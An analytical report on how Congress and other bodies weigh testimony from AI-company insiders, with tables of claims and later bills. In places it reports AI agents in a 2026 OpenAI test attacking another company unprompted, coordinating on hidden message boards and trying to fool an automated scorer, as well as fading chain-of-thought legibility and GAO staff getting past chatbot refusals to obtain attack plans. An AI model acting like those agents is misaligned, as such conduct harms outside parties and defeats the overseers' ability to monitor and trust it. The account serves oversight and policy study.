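| The Superalignment team struggled to get resources (Saunders) | Direct observation | OpenAI said a different safety team had full support | The team's leaders resigned and the team no longer exists | Partly confirmed |
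| There were several rogue swarms at OpenAI (Kokotajlo) | Second-hand | OpenAI itself described earlier message boards | METR did not investigate them | Partly confirmed |
| People are losing the ability to follow models' reasoning (Kokotajlo) | Second-hand, plus his own judgment | No answer at the hearing | Other researchers agree, but METR could still read most of the July records | Partly confirmed |
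| The agents in the July breach had done reasonably well on alignment tests (Kokotajlo) | Source not given | No answer at the hearing | None public | Untested |
| Colleagues at AI companies also fear a catastrophe (Coxon) | Direct observation of colleagues | Anthropic's chief executive has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent | A few researchers have said so publicly | Partly confirmed |

### The GPT-4 test in India

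Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, ran on OpenAI's technology. It became notorious in February 2023, when it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Users in India had encountered it months earlier, and Fortune (2023) traced one support-forum post to November 2022. A Microsoft executive had claimed that Sydney ran in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reported that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases.

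A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". GPT-4 did not exist in 2020, so the statement was probably accurate about how the tests began, but it left out what Microsoft added to them in 2022.

In October 2023 Microsoft wrote that it had put several frontier models, "including GPT-4", through the review process of its joint safety board with OpenAI. That would be true even if the review took place after people in India had started using the model. But the same document describes a "comprehensive pre-release review process", so most readers would have assumed that the review came first.

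The *New York Times* published a former OpenAI employee's account of the India test in June 2024. Microsoft denied the account and then admitted the test had happened, according to an August letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan. Toner described the test to senators in September, after Microsoft's admission. The admission is strong evidence because Microsoft had good reason to avoid making it, but it does not necessarily confirm Toner's figure of tens of thousands of users.

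Microsoft's first denial may have been honest, since a spokesperson might not know which model engineers had used in a trial on another continent. But it was wrong, and a committee that accepted it would have dismissed a true claim.

Warren and Trahan (2024) also asked OpenAI for a list of every time one of its products had bypassed safety protocols and a flowchart showing who could veto a release. A complete list would have shown whether the India case was an exception.

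### The week of testing for GPT-4o

The best evidence that OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, is a *Washington Post* report from that July, carried by the Sun Journal. The report draws on three people familiar with the tests and a representative of the OpenAI team responsible for them.

OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date when the team began checking the model for catastrophic risks, as a new company procedure required. The team finished the checks in one week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. Fortune (2024) later reported that staff had nine days, but two extra days make little difference to the complaint.

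The team's representative called the timing "squeezed" but thought a week was enough. His team had spent the preceding weeks on dry runs and had evaluators in different cities ready to start. It had also agreed with company leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners, but she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

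OpenAI also wrote, in an entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had worked with GPT-4o for several months before the launch. This is consistent with the *Post*'s account because the outside testers saw snapshots from different stages of training, while the team was waiting for the version OpenAI planned to release. Tests of an early snapshot can miss abilities that the model gains later.

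OpenAI's representative therefore confirmed that the process was rushed. Nobody has shown that the team missed a danger, and even employees who were dismayed by the process had expected the model to pass. The fallback was a sensible precaution, but it would have helped only if a week of testing was enough to reveal a problem.

Saunders had charged more broadly that OpenAI often chose a release date first and decided on the safety work afterwards. GPT-4o fits his description closely, but it is only one launch. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, a description the company disputed. In 2026 OpenAI executives reportedly told two worried employees that tests had to move as fast as possible. These reports make Saunders's charge more believable, although he had left OpenAI before the GPT-4o launch and the events they describe.

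### Security and safety teams at OpenAI

Saunders's claim that engineers could have stolen OpenAI's models is much harder to check. In July 2024, two months before he testified, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and obtained details about its technology. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI.

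The breach does not confirm Saunders's claim, although it exposed a real weakness while he worked at OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) reports that the hacker stole discussions from an employee forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI attributed the attack to one person with no known link to a foreign government and did not consider it a threat to national security.

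Saunders was instead describing what engineers with legitimate access to the company's network could do. A company can have an insecure staff forum and well-guarded models, or the reverse. The breach and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure in 2026 both support his wider complaint that the company did not give security enough priority, but neither shows what an ordinary engineer could have copied in 2023. An old security audit or the access records might show that.

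His account of the Superalignment team has better support. He belonged to the team, its leaders resigned, and OpenAI moved its staff to other parts of the company. In October 2024, a month after the testimony, Miles Brundage announced that OpenAI was also disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led and moving its staff to other teams, Fortune reported.

Safety researchers may have more influence on a product if they work beside the people building it, so breaking up a safety team does not prove neglect. The representative who spoke to the *Post* said that his team, which ran the GPT-4o tests, had the full support of top executives. He and Saunders could both be right, because they worked on different teams. To find out whether Superalignment lacked computing power, a committee would need to know how much the team asked for and how much it received.

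### Kokotajlo on swarms and hidden reasoning

Kokotajlo's claim of "multiple rogue swarms" fits what OpenAI disclosed about earlier message boards and the compromise of its infrastructure. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) mentions both, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent either. But Kokotajlo probably relied on the same disclosures, so they do not independently support his claim.

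Whether there were several swarms also depends on what counts as a swarm. The 1,200 agents on the July message board clearly qualify, but three agents leaving each other notes in May might not. Separate groups could have used the separate boards, or the boards could have come from repeated OpenAI runs of the same kind of test. The logs that Casar requested could show how many agents used each board and what they did there. They might also show whether one of the groups "seriously" compromised OpenAI's infrastructure, as Kokotajlo said.

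Kokotajlo's claim about reasoning describes a trend, so a single incident can't settle it. He said that for the past few years people could get a decent understanding of a model's thoughts by reading its chain of thought, but that this "golden era" seemed to be ending. Hobbhahn warned at the same hearing that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Their agreement shows that the concern isn't limited to one former OpenAI employee, but it doesn't measure the trend.

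The report that GPT-6 Astra's thinking is less visible than earlier models' is better evidence, because it concerns an actual design choice. But METR could still work out from the July records why the agents had joined the attack, so the decline in visibility looks real but incomplete. Researchers could measure it by planting known misbehaviour in the records of successive models and counting how often a reader of the chain of thought catches it.

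### What Coxon's colleagues believe

Others at Anthropic also feared a catastrophe, which makes Coxon's warning harder to dismiss. The three Anthropic researchers whom Hawley cited in his September letter had publicly given their odds of human extinction "just this week", according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. Coxon resigned at about the same time, so he may be one of the three, in which case only two colleagues offer independent support.

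Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent suggests that the fear extends to the top of the company, although his figure also covers disasters short of extinction. Toner's 2024 testimony about staff across the industry supports the same conclusion.

Nobody has established how many of Coxon's colleagues agree with him. People who fear a catastrophe have more reason to speak publicly than people who find the idea silly, so counting public statements would probably exaggerate the share who agree. Staff who worry about their jobs might stay quiet, which would lower the count. An anonymous survey run by someone outside the company would be much more informative.

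### Forecasts that have not expired

In September 2024 Saunders called it plausible that a company could build AGI "in as little as three years", which would be September 2027. By late 2026 AI systems had made major progress on some kinds of highly skilled work. Hobbhahn cited an unreleased OpenAI model that had produced a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Kokotajlo said that AI wrote almost all the code at the leading companies.

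OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work, requires more than this. Kokotajlo himself still described people as managers of AI employees and thought that even automated AI research was probably a year or more away. Saunders's forecast has not come true, but the period it covers has not ended.

Saunders's forecast that AGI was plausible within three years will be hard to judge even after September 2027, because he gave no probability and a plausible event may not happen. The forecast would look unreasonable only if progress stopped so completely that three years had never been realistic, and nothing up to late 2026 suggests that.

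Kokotajlo has been more precise, and his dates have changed:

- In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported that he saw a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2027.
- *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and several colleagues published in April 2025, has AI companies automating their own research during 2027.
- In September 2026 he told senators that there was about a 50 percent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028.

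The dates have moved back by roughly a year, but they do not all describe the same event. OpenAI's definition of AGI covers most jobs, not only AI research. *AI 2027* presents one detailed scenario, which is different from giving a probability for a date. If companies automate AI research first and use it to reach AGI, as Kokotajlo expects, his date for AGI has probably moved back by more than a year.

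Forecasts should change with new evidence, but it would be worrying if the predicted date always stayed the same distance away. If "by 2027" meant the end of that year, the date he gave in 2024 was three and a half years off when the *Times* reported it, and the date he gave in 2026 was two and a quarter years off when he testified. His expected date therefore got closer, but by only 15 months over the 27 months between the report and his testimony.

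It is too early to check Kokotajlo's latest forecast, which gives a 50 percent chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 5 percent. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given it ten times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given that outcome less than twice the probability Kokotajlo did (95 percent against 50). One miss would therefore be only weak evidence that Kokotajlo is a poor forecaster. Senators would learn more from his results on dozens of dated forecasts.

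He also told them that he had predicted the decline in readable reasoning. A committee would need the original prediction, with its date and exact wording, to give him credit for that.

One of Saunders's warnings has partly come true. He told senators that AGI could cause catastrophic harm by carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, and that OpenAI might miss dangerous capabilities in future systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being instructed to, although they were not AGI and the attack was not catastrophic. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so it had not missed that capability. It is still unclear when OpenAI learned of the attack.

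### Did direct observations hold up better?

Neither of the two confirmed claims in the table is clearly a direct observation, although direct observations ought to be the most reliable kind of claim because the witness was there. Toner cited press reports for one and relied on other people for the second. Saunders's two observations and Coxon's account of his colleagues are untested or only partly confirmed.

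The likely reason is that Toner, who had confidentiality obligations, chose examples that reporters had already investigated. Microsoft and OpenAI had by then answered questions about them. Saunders told senators something new about OpenAI's access controls, and the evidence that could confirm it is mostly in OpenAI's own records. A claim like his can be harder to confirm because few people besides the witness know about it.

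Eight claims are also far too few to compare the two groups. If the two confirmations were distributed at random, both would fall among the five claims that were not direct observations about 36 percent of the time (10 of 28 possible pairs). Toner was a director when Microsoft ran its test in India. If she learned of it through the board, her claim arguably belongs with the direct observations, and moving it there would remove the difference by giving each group one confirmation out of four.

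The lack of any contradicted claim is also only weak evidence that insiders' claims are accurate. These are prominent claims by a few willing witnesses, not a random sample of what insiders say. And while OpenAI's records stay private, outsiders can't tell a false account of its access controls from a true one. OpenAI might reasonably leave a false claim unanswered rather than publish its security history to refute one former engineer.

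## Why insider accounts can mislead, and what can correct them

When a company holds the evidence, a committee often has to judge a claim by the witness's credibility. Honest mistakes are probably a greater danger than lies. An insider can mislead senators by describing a company that has since changed, or by mistaking one team's experience for everyone's.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI about two years before he testified about rogue agents, so any supervision he saw there was applied to much weaker systems. In the year he left, Toner told senators that agents were "pretty basic". By July 2026, hundreds of agents had attacked another company.

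A former employee's knowledge of a company's habits usually stays accurate longer than their technical knowledge. An engineer may fix a security hole in an afternoon, and a description of a model's abilities can be wrong within months. Saunders's complaint that OpenAI put release dates ahead of safety work came up again in 2026, long after he had left. That is decent evidence of a habit, but it isn't evidence that the security weaknesses he described still exist.

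A senator can correct for much of the outdated information in such testimony by asking the witness to date each observation, then asking the company what has changed since. Committees can also look for people who left recently, as the New York City Council did with Coxon, who testified within weeks of resigning. But these witnesses often have the most to lose by testifying, because they know the secrets that companies most want to protect and may still need the company's cooperation to sell their shares.

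### Work divided between teams

AI companies split their work among many teams, and security rules keep some staff out of each other's projects. Saunders and the representative of the team that tested GPT-4o gave very different accounts of how well OpenAI supported safety work, and a committee that heard only one of them would have had a misleading picture.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Saunders could check for himself what his own access would let him copy, but to say that hundreds of other engineers could have done the same, he also had to know what access they had. He may well have known, but a committee would want to ask. One good witness can establish that something happened, but establishing what a company usually does takes witnesses from several teams.

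Company representatives have the same problem. Dwyer knew OpenAI's policy on retaliation but had played no part in the dismissals the council asked about. A policy executive tends to know a little about the whole company, while an engineer tends to know a lot about one part of it. Committees could hear from both, and from the few managers who receive reports from many teams, such as a chief information security officer.

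Better security may make this worse, because former employees will have less to tell a committee if fewer people can see each project.

### People who leave and speak out

Suppose two companies each employ 1,000 researchers, and 50 at the first and 500 at the second think their company is reckless. Five of these worried researchers resign from each company and testify. Senators can learn almost nothing from the number of witnesses about how many colleagues agree with them. That number depends more on who can afford to resign and who is willing to face the publicity.

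Selection can also hide concern, because people who are very frightened of AI may never apply for a job building it.

Selection bias matters much less when a witness describes a particular event. An unusual witness is a poor guide to what colleagues think but can still be right about what happened, as with the testimony to senators that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

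To learn what colleagues think, a committee could choose staff at random and interview them in confidence. This would be "police patrol" oversight, whereas a resignation works like a fire alarm. Even ten interviews would help. If half the staff share a concern, the chance that none of the ten shares it is about one in a thousand. If only 5 percent of staff share it, the chance is about 60 percent. The method works only if people answer honestly, so the company must not learn who said what.

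### Money, reputation and new jobs

Several insider witnesses had something to gain. Wynn-Williams had just published a memoir. Devin Kim was suing xAI and ran a nonprofit that warns about AI. Kokotajlo leads a group whose forecasts will get more attention if legislators take his fears seriously.

Many former employees, though, have a financial incentive not to criticise AI companies. Kokotajlo risked his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and nonprofit jobs rarely pay as much as jobs at AI companies. Someone who already believes AI is dangerous is also more likely to take a job warning about it, and a job taken because of that belief is not a reason to doubt it.

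A witness's concern for their reputation is harder to allow for. A person who has publicly predicted a catastrophe has a reason to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation, and may do so without noticing or intending to deceive. A committee can reduce the problem by asking what evidence would change the witness's mind.

Company representatives do no better on the same test. When Dwyer, Graham, Friend and Cahill spoke to the New York City Council, each worked for a company whose conduct was in question. They had salaries, careers and perhaps shares to protect, and they knew that a careless sentence could turn up in a lawsuit. A legislator who discounts Kokotajlo because he leads an advocacy-minded nonprofit should discount them too, though none of this makes their answers false.

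Asking whether a particular statement harmed the speaker's own interests is more useful than asking who has a motive. American courts sometimes admit a second-hand statement for a similar reason, because it was damaging to the person who made it. Mitchell criticised Google's incentives but credited its executives with supporting her team. Toner, who had helped remove Altman as chief executive, told Hawley that Altman's assurance about testing could be called accurate. Both concessions weakened the witness's own case, which makes them more believable. OpenAI's admission that it could have reacted sooner to early signals is more believable for the same reason.

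Committees could also ask every witness, including the company's, to list shares, lawsuits, book contracts and funders before the hearing.

### Whom committees invite

The selection continues when a chair decides whom to call. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, built a dataset of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. A quarter of the witnesses were government agency officials, about 9 percent came from corporations, and slightly less came from universities and think tanks.

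The three political scientists sorted witnesses into 18 types by the organisation they came from, with no type for former employees. Toner and Harris both had university posts in 2024, so they would probably have been counted as researchers, but it is unclear how Saunders would have been classified. The study can show the pressures on a chair, but not how often Congress hears from company insiders.

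They also measured how much "analytical" information witnesses gave, meaning falsifiable claims about a policy, by counting certain keywords in House transcripts from ten Congresses. Agency officials and researchers used these keywords at the highest rates, and private citizens and religious groups at the lowest. In a typical testimony of 1,923 words, officials used about 32 more keywords than citizens did.

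Counting words doesn't show whether a statement is true. It may also undervalue the kind of evidence insiders are best placed to give. Sattizahn's account of a deleted interview was specific enough for a committee to investigate, but the study's method would tend to class it as non-analytical because it was a personal story.

Committees invited more researchers and officials when a hearing had no bill attached, and more unions, trade associations and membership groups when it did. Ban and colleagues explain that a chair without a bill can still use the hearing to learn, while a chair with one needs to build support and find out who will object. When the president came from the other party, committees called relatively fewer agency officials and more outside researchers.

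*How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025), an article about their later book, says that legislators strategically choose witnesses who suit their political interests. That fits some of the hearings on AI. Hawley announced his liability bill the day before his September 2026 hearing, where Ohm argued for an even stricter rule. But Hawley had also invited Altman, who declined, so Hawley isn't solely responsible for OpenAI's absence from the panel.

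A committee's choice of witnesses also depends on its staff's expertise. In 1995 a new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on internal information invited far fewer scientific and technical witnesses afterwards. A likely reason is that finding the right expert takes some expertise. A committee without technical staff may choose the best-known former employee over an obscure one who ran the relevant tests.

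### Leach's study of the Senate's AI hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers a much smaller set of hearings in more detail. These are the six that Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of recordings. Leach listed the witnesses by affiliation, then marked statements, mostly about three lines long, and grouped them into themes.

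Three ideas came up often among industry witnesses, and senators took them up:

- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies are building it in line with American values, so strict rules would help China or imitate it.

Leach argues that together these ideas made present harms seem a price worth paying and made strong regulation seem impossible or un-American.

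The paper describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. In one place it puts industry at ten of sixteen participants, although its own table has 21 names. The labels in that table allow several counts:

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled only as technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also people with a second label, such as academia (Marcus, Bengio, Mitchell) | 11 | 52% |
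| Also people labelled as formerly in industry (Toner, Saunders) | 13 | 62% |

Counting Harris, who spent five years at Meta, would bring the industry total to 14, but the table lists him as formerly in civil society. Industry was the largest group however the witnesses are counted. Whether it dominated depends on whether Saunders and Toner, who came to criticise OpenAI, are grouped with Altman, who came to speak for it, and they clearly don't belong together in a study of bias.

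The paper's best example shows how a qualification can disappear. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Insider warnings can lose their qualifications in the same way. Saunders limited his claim about biological threats to the help AI could give experts, and a hurried senator could easily leave out the word "experts".

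Another of Leach's examples is weaker. Leach quotes William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia, who said the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony. He may have heard it elsewhere in the industry or thought of a common phrase himself.

Leach quotes representative examples but does not count how often each theme appeared. The examples all come from the first five hearings, and none come from the four insiders at the sixth. The study is good evidence of how industry arguments entered the earlier hearings, but it does not test whether former insiders changed the discussion. Leach also assumes that AI models only predict and never learn, and that the industry's promises will not come true. Readers who disagree can still accept the point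 about Blumenthal and Altman, because the transcripts show it.

### Subpoenaed documents and visiting investigators

Haugen and Wynn-Williams chose which documents senators saw, but when a committee issues a subpoena, it decides what to ask for. A subpoena is probably the best way to find out who knew what and when, for example from the emails between OpenAI's executives and the two employees who warned them.

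Subpoenas can also miss things, because people make decisions in conversation and some delete their messages. The company's lawyers initially decide which files match the request, and a broad request can produce more documents than a small committee staff can review. An insider can help by naming the meeting, team or test that matters. Insiders can also explain what documents mean, as Wynn-Williams did with Facebook's notes about Guo Wengui.

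On-site investigators can examine evidence that is too technical or too large for a committee. METR researchers who visited OpenAI established what its agents had done in one week of July, using records that no former employee had seen. But they depended on OpenAI for the data and the time. Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that six research groups said in September that the agents had passed messages through at least ten other sites that nobody had disclosed. The METR researchers were careful, but investigators who rely on a company for access may miss what outsiders can find on the public internet. Investigators with legal powers could follow such leads back into the company's records.

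### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has tested AI chatbots without the companies' cooperation. In the spring of 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, its staff posed as ordinary users and tried to get four popular chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to help plan an attack.

The GAO chose the four chatbots using survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk (2026). It randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a bomb and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards every time and had usable information from each chatbot within 12 hours.

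The GAO then checked what it could of the chatbots' plans. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that experts confirmed the suggested explosives would detonate and the attack on the grid would have an effect. The GAO called the plans largely viable. They still contained errors, including a date that did not match the intended event, incorrect maps and overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

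Unlike a former employee, the GAO investigators had never worked at the companies and did not have to rely on memory. They could also examine the product itself instead of a company's description of it. A company representative who tells senators that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests now has to explain how GAO staff got around the refusals.

Anthropic raised the most important objection, questioning whether the chatbots gave the investigators anything an ordinary internet search would not have. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its task. Without that comparison, the tests show that safeguards failed, but not how much more dangerous the failure makes an attacker. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently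 separate these from what ChatGPT had supplied.

The GAO ran only four tests. If the safeguards stopped half of all such attempts, all four would still have succeeded about 6 percent of the time. The safeguards are therefore fairly unlikely to stop most people with the investigators' skill and patience, though the tests can't rule that out. Less skilled users might succeed less often. The GAO acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant and did not support a ranking of the companies.

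The results were also already becoming outdated when they were made public on 18 November. OpenAI pointed out that the GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). The company reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this. Unlike a witness who has left a lab and cannot go back for another look, the GAO could repeat its tests on newer models.

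The GAO's Kevin Walsh, quoted by FedScoop, concluded that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies". The tests support this conclusion for cases where people try to misuse a chatbot. They provide no evidence about agents that act without instructions. They also do not show whether anyone at the four companies knew of the weaknesses and released the models anyway, so a committee would still need documents or an insider to establish that.

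### Sworn evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit purpose he had given money to support. Former OpenAI leaders gave depositions in the case, answering lawyers' questions under oath before trial. Congress rarely questions witnesses this way. Federal rules normally allow up to seven hours for a deposition, and lawyers for the other side can ask questions too, whereas a House member gets five minutes to question a witness at a hearing.

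Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a deposition in October 2025. As a director, he had voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Before the vote, he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

When the lawyers asked Sutskever where the memo's contents came from, he said that most of the screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had believed what she told him and had not checked some of it with the people involved. He acknowledged that part of what he had thought he knew was second-hand, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was. A committee that saw only the memo might have treated it as the direct observation of a very senior insider.

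This means a committee should question Murati next, although she, and therefore the memo, may have been right. It also affects how much weight to give the directors who removed Altman. Toner read the memo, so where she and Sutskever relied on the same screenshots, their agreement is not independent support.

The lawyers could also examine Sutskever's interests. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI but had left to start a competing company. Those interests conflict, and it is hard to say which would have influenced him more.

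Courts are generally stricter than committees about second-hand evidence, but the parties choose the subject. Musk's case was about promises made to a charity and its donors, so the lawyers had little reason to ask how OpenAI monitored its models in 2026. Much of the evidence concerned events from 2015 to 2023. Musk also owns a competitor, and both sides wanted to win more than they wanted to inform the public. A Senate committee could use court-style questioning without the dispute by giving experienced staff lawyers several hours to question a witness before the hearing.

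### Closed briefings and public hearings

On 16 September 2026, two weeks before Hawley's hearing, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing on AI for members of Congress. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Stan reported beforehand that the briefing would last an hour, with no speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

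Sanders had billed the briefing as bipartisan, but John Kennedy was the only Republican senator there, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). No one testified under oath, and there was no transcript, so the public learned only what participants chose to tell reporters. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" to act and called the breach a "little Chernobyl".

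The same article says the agents tried to hide their actions from human supervisors, but the investigators had found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. Cotra was well placed to explain the difference to lawmakers. Without a record, outsiders can't tell whether she did, or whether anyone challenged Hinton's estimate of a year.

A private briefing lets a senator admit to not understanding a technical point without appearing foolish on television, and it lets insiders discuss security flaws and trade secrets more safely. These reasons for privacy hardly applied to Sanders's briefing, because Hinton and Tegmark had expressed their fears in public for years and Cotra's findings had been published in August.

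Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue for open hearings in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Their main example is the nine private "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer organised as Senate majority leader. Technology executives had extraordinary access to senators, the press could not watch, and the Senate never released a full record. The resulting report stressed new funding for AI and gave little attention to safeguards. Hickok and Rotenberg believe the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills, because the public never understood the proposals.

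That last claim is doubtful. Blumenthal and Hawley held six public hearings on AI in the same Congress, and the main proposals still did not pass. Hickok and Rotenberg also have a stake in the question, since they run an AI policy group and have both testified before Congress, Rotenberg dozens of times.

Former employees are more reliable on whether executives' public statements were true. Hawley could ask Toner about Altman's promise of extensive testing only because Altman had made it in public, and Wynn-Williams could challenge Zuckerberg's 2018 answer about China for the same reason. If an executive gave a similar assurance at Schumer's closed forum, a former employee who knows it was false may never hear about it.

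Hickok and Rotenberg cite the 9/11 Commission, which held public hearings even though its subject was national security. It heard public testimony from 160 witnesses and interviewed more than 1,200 people, mostly in private. Its example therefore supports combining public hearings with private interviews.

A committee can hold a closed session with an oath and a transcript, then publish the transcript with the secrets removed. A witness who lied there would face the same legal risk as one who lied in public. An informal briefing with a single senator leaves no record, and the false-statement law probably doesn't cover it. An engineer could describe an unrepaired security hole in the closed session and testify publicly about when managers first heard of it.

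## What legislators did after hearing insiders

Several senators who questioned former employees in September 2024 later sponsored bills on subjects the witnesses had raised. None of the bills below had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors who took part in the hearing | Main effect | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (May 2025) | Hawley and Blackburn, as co-sponsors | Forbids retaliation against staff who report AI dangers | Pending |
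| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Durbin and Hawley | Lets people harmed by AI systems sue under product liability rules | Not passed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Hawley and Blumenthal | Makes developers put advanced systems through a federal testing programme | Not passed |
| Kill switch bill (2026) | Kennedy | Requires a kill switch in advanced models | Blocked by Rand Paul in September |
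| Liability bill for AI agents (2026) | Hawley | Makes companies pay for recklessly designed agents | Not passed |

Some of these match the witnesses' requests closely. Saunders wanted outside tests before release, and Toner and Harris wanted clearer liability. But Blumenthal and Hawley had published a plan for AI law in September 2023, a year before the four insiders testified, and it included licences, an independent oversight body and liability for harm. In June 2023 they had introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies over what their systems generate. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill that December, and it expired with that Congress. The insiders probably gave the two senators better arguments for ideas they already held.

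Congress did pass a law against one harm Harris had described. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Cruz and Klobuchar had introduced the bill in June 2024, three months before Harris testified, so it didn't originate with that testimony.

### The frontier proposals of 2026

In early December 2026, members of Congress were promoting five main proposals on frontier models.

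| Proposal | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Large developers write plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and accept outside audits | Introduced 23 July and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Frontier developers adopt safety frameworks and report incidents | Outline published 19 November; bill text to follow |
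| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Developers of the most advanced AI accept federal oversight | Announced 3 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Companies keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems | Introduced 23 July; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Companies never develop or deploy superintelligence | Announced 3 September; both sponsors still promoting it |

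The FRONTIER Act would require more of larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce could license outside auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

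The SAFE AI Act addresses many of the same issues. It would add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, described the MONITOR Act as "commonsense regulations" in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called in September for a law to put independent monitors inside all the AI companies. The bill's name suggests that he kept the idea.

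Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system and could fine the company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Yet the bill might not have covered the breach of Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to other people. The bill also covers an operator only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt a brand-new model.

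The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. A court would have to decide what "match" means for a system that proves theorems better than most mathematicians but can't reliably run an office.

### Whom the sponsors credit

Most of these sponsors talk about rogue agents rather than witnesses. If a witness had persuaded them, they might well have mentioned it. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Don Beyer cited recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts", which could include Kokotajlo and Coxon but also academics who never worked at an AI company. Schiff wrote that he had spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers, but named none of them.

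This is only weak evidence that the witnesses lacked influence, because politicians often don't name their sources and their staff may have read the testimony closely. But members did name or describe insiders in their letters to OpenAI. Hawley cited three Anthropic researchers, and House Democrats asked about the researchers OpenAI had dismissed. An insider usually knows about one company's conduct, which is more useful for an investigation than for a bill that sets rules for every company.

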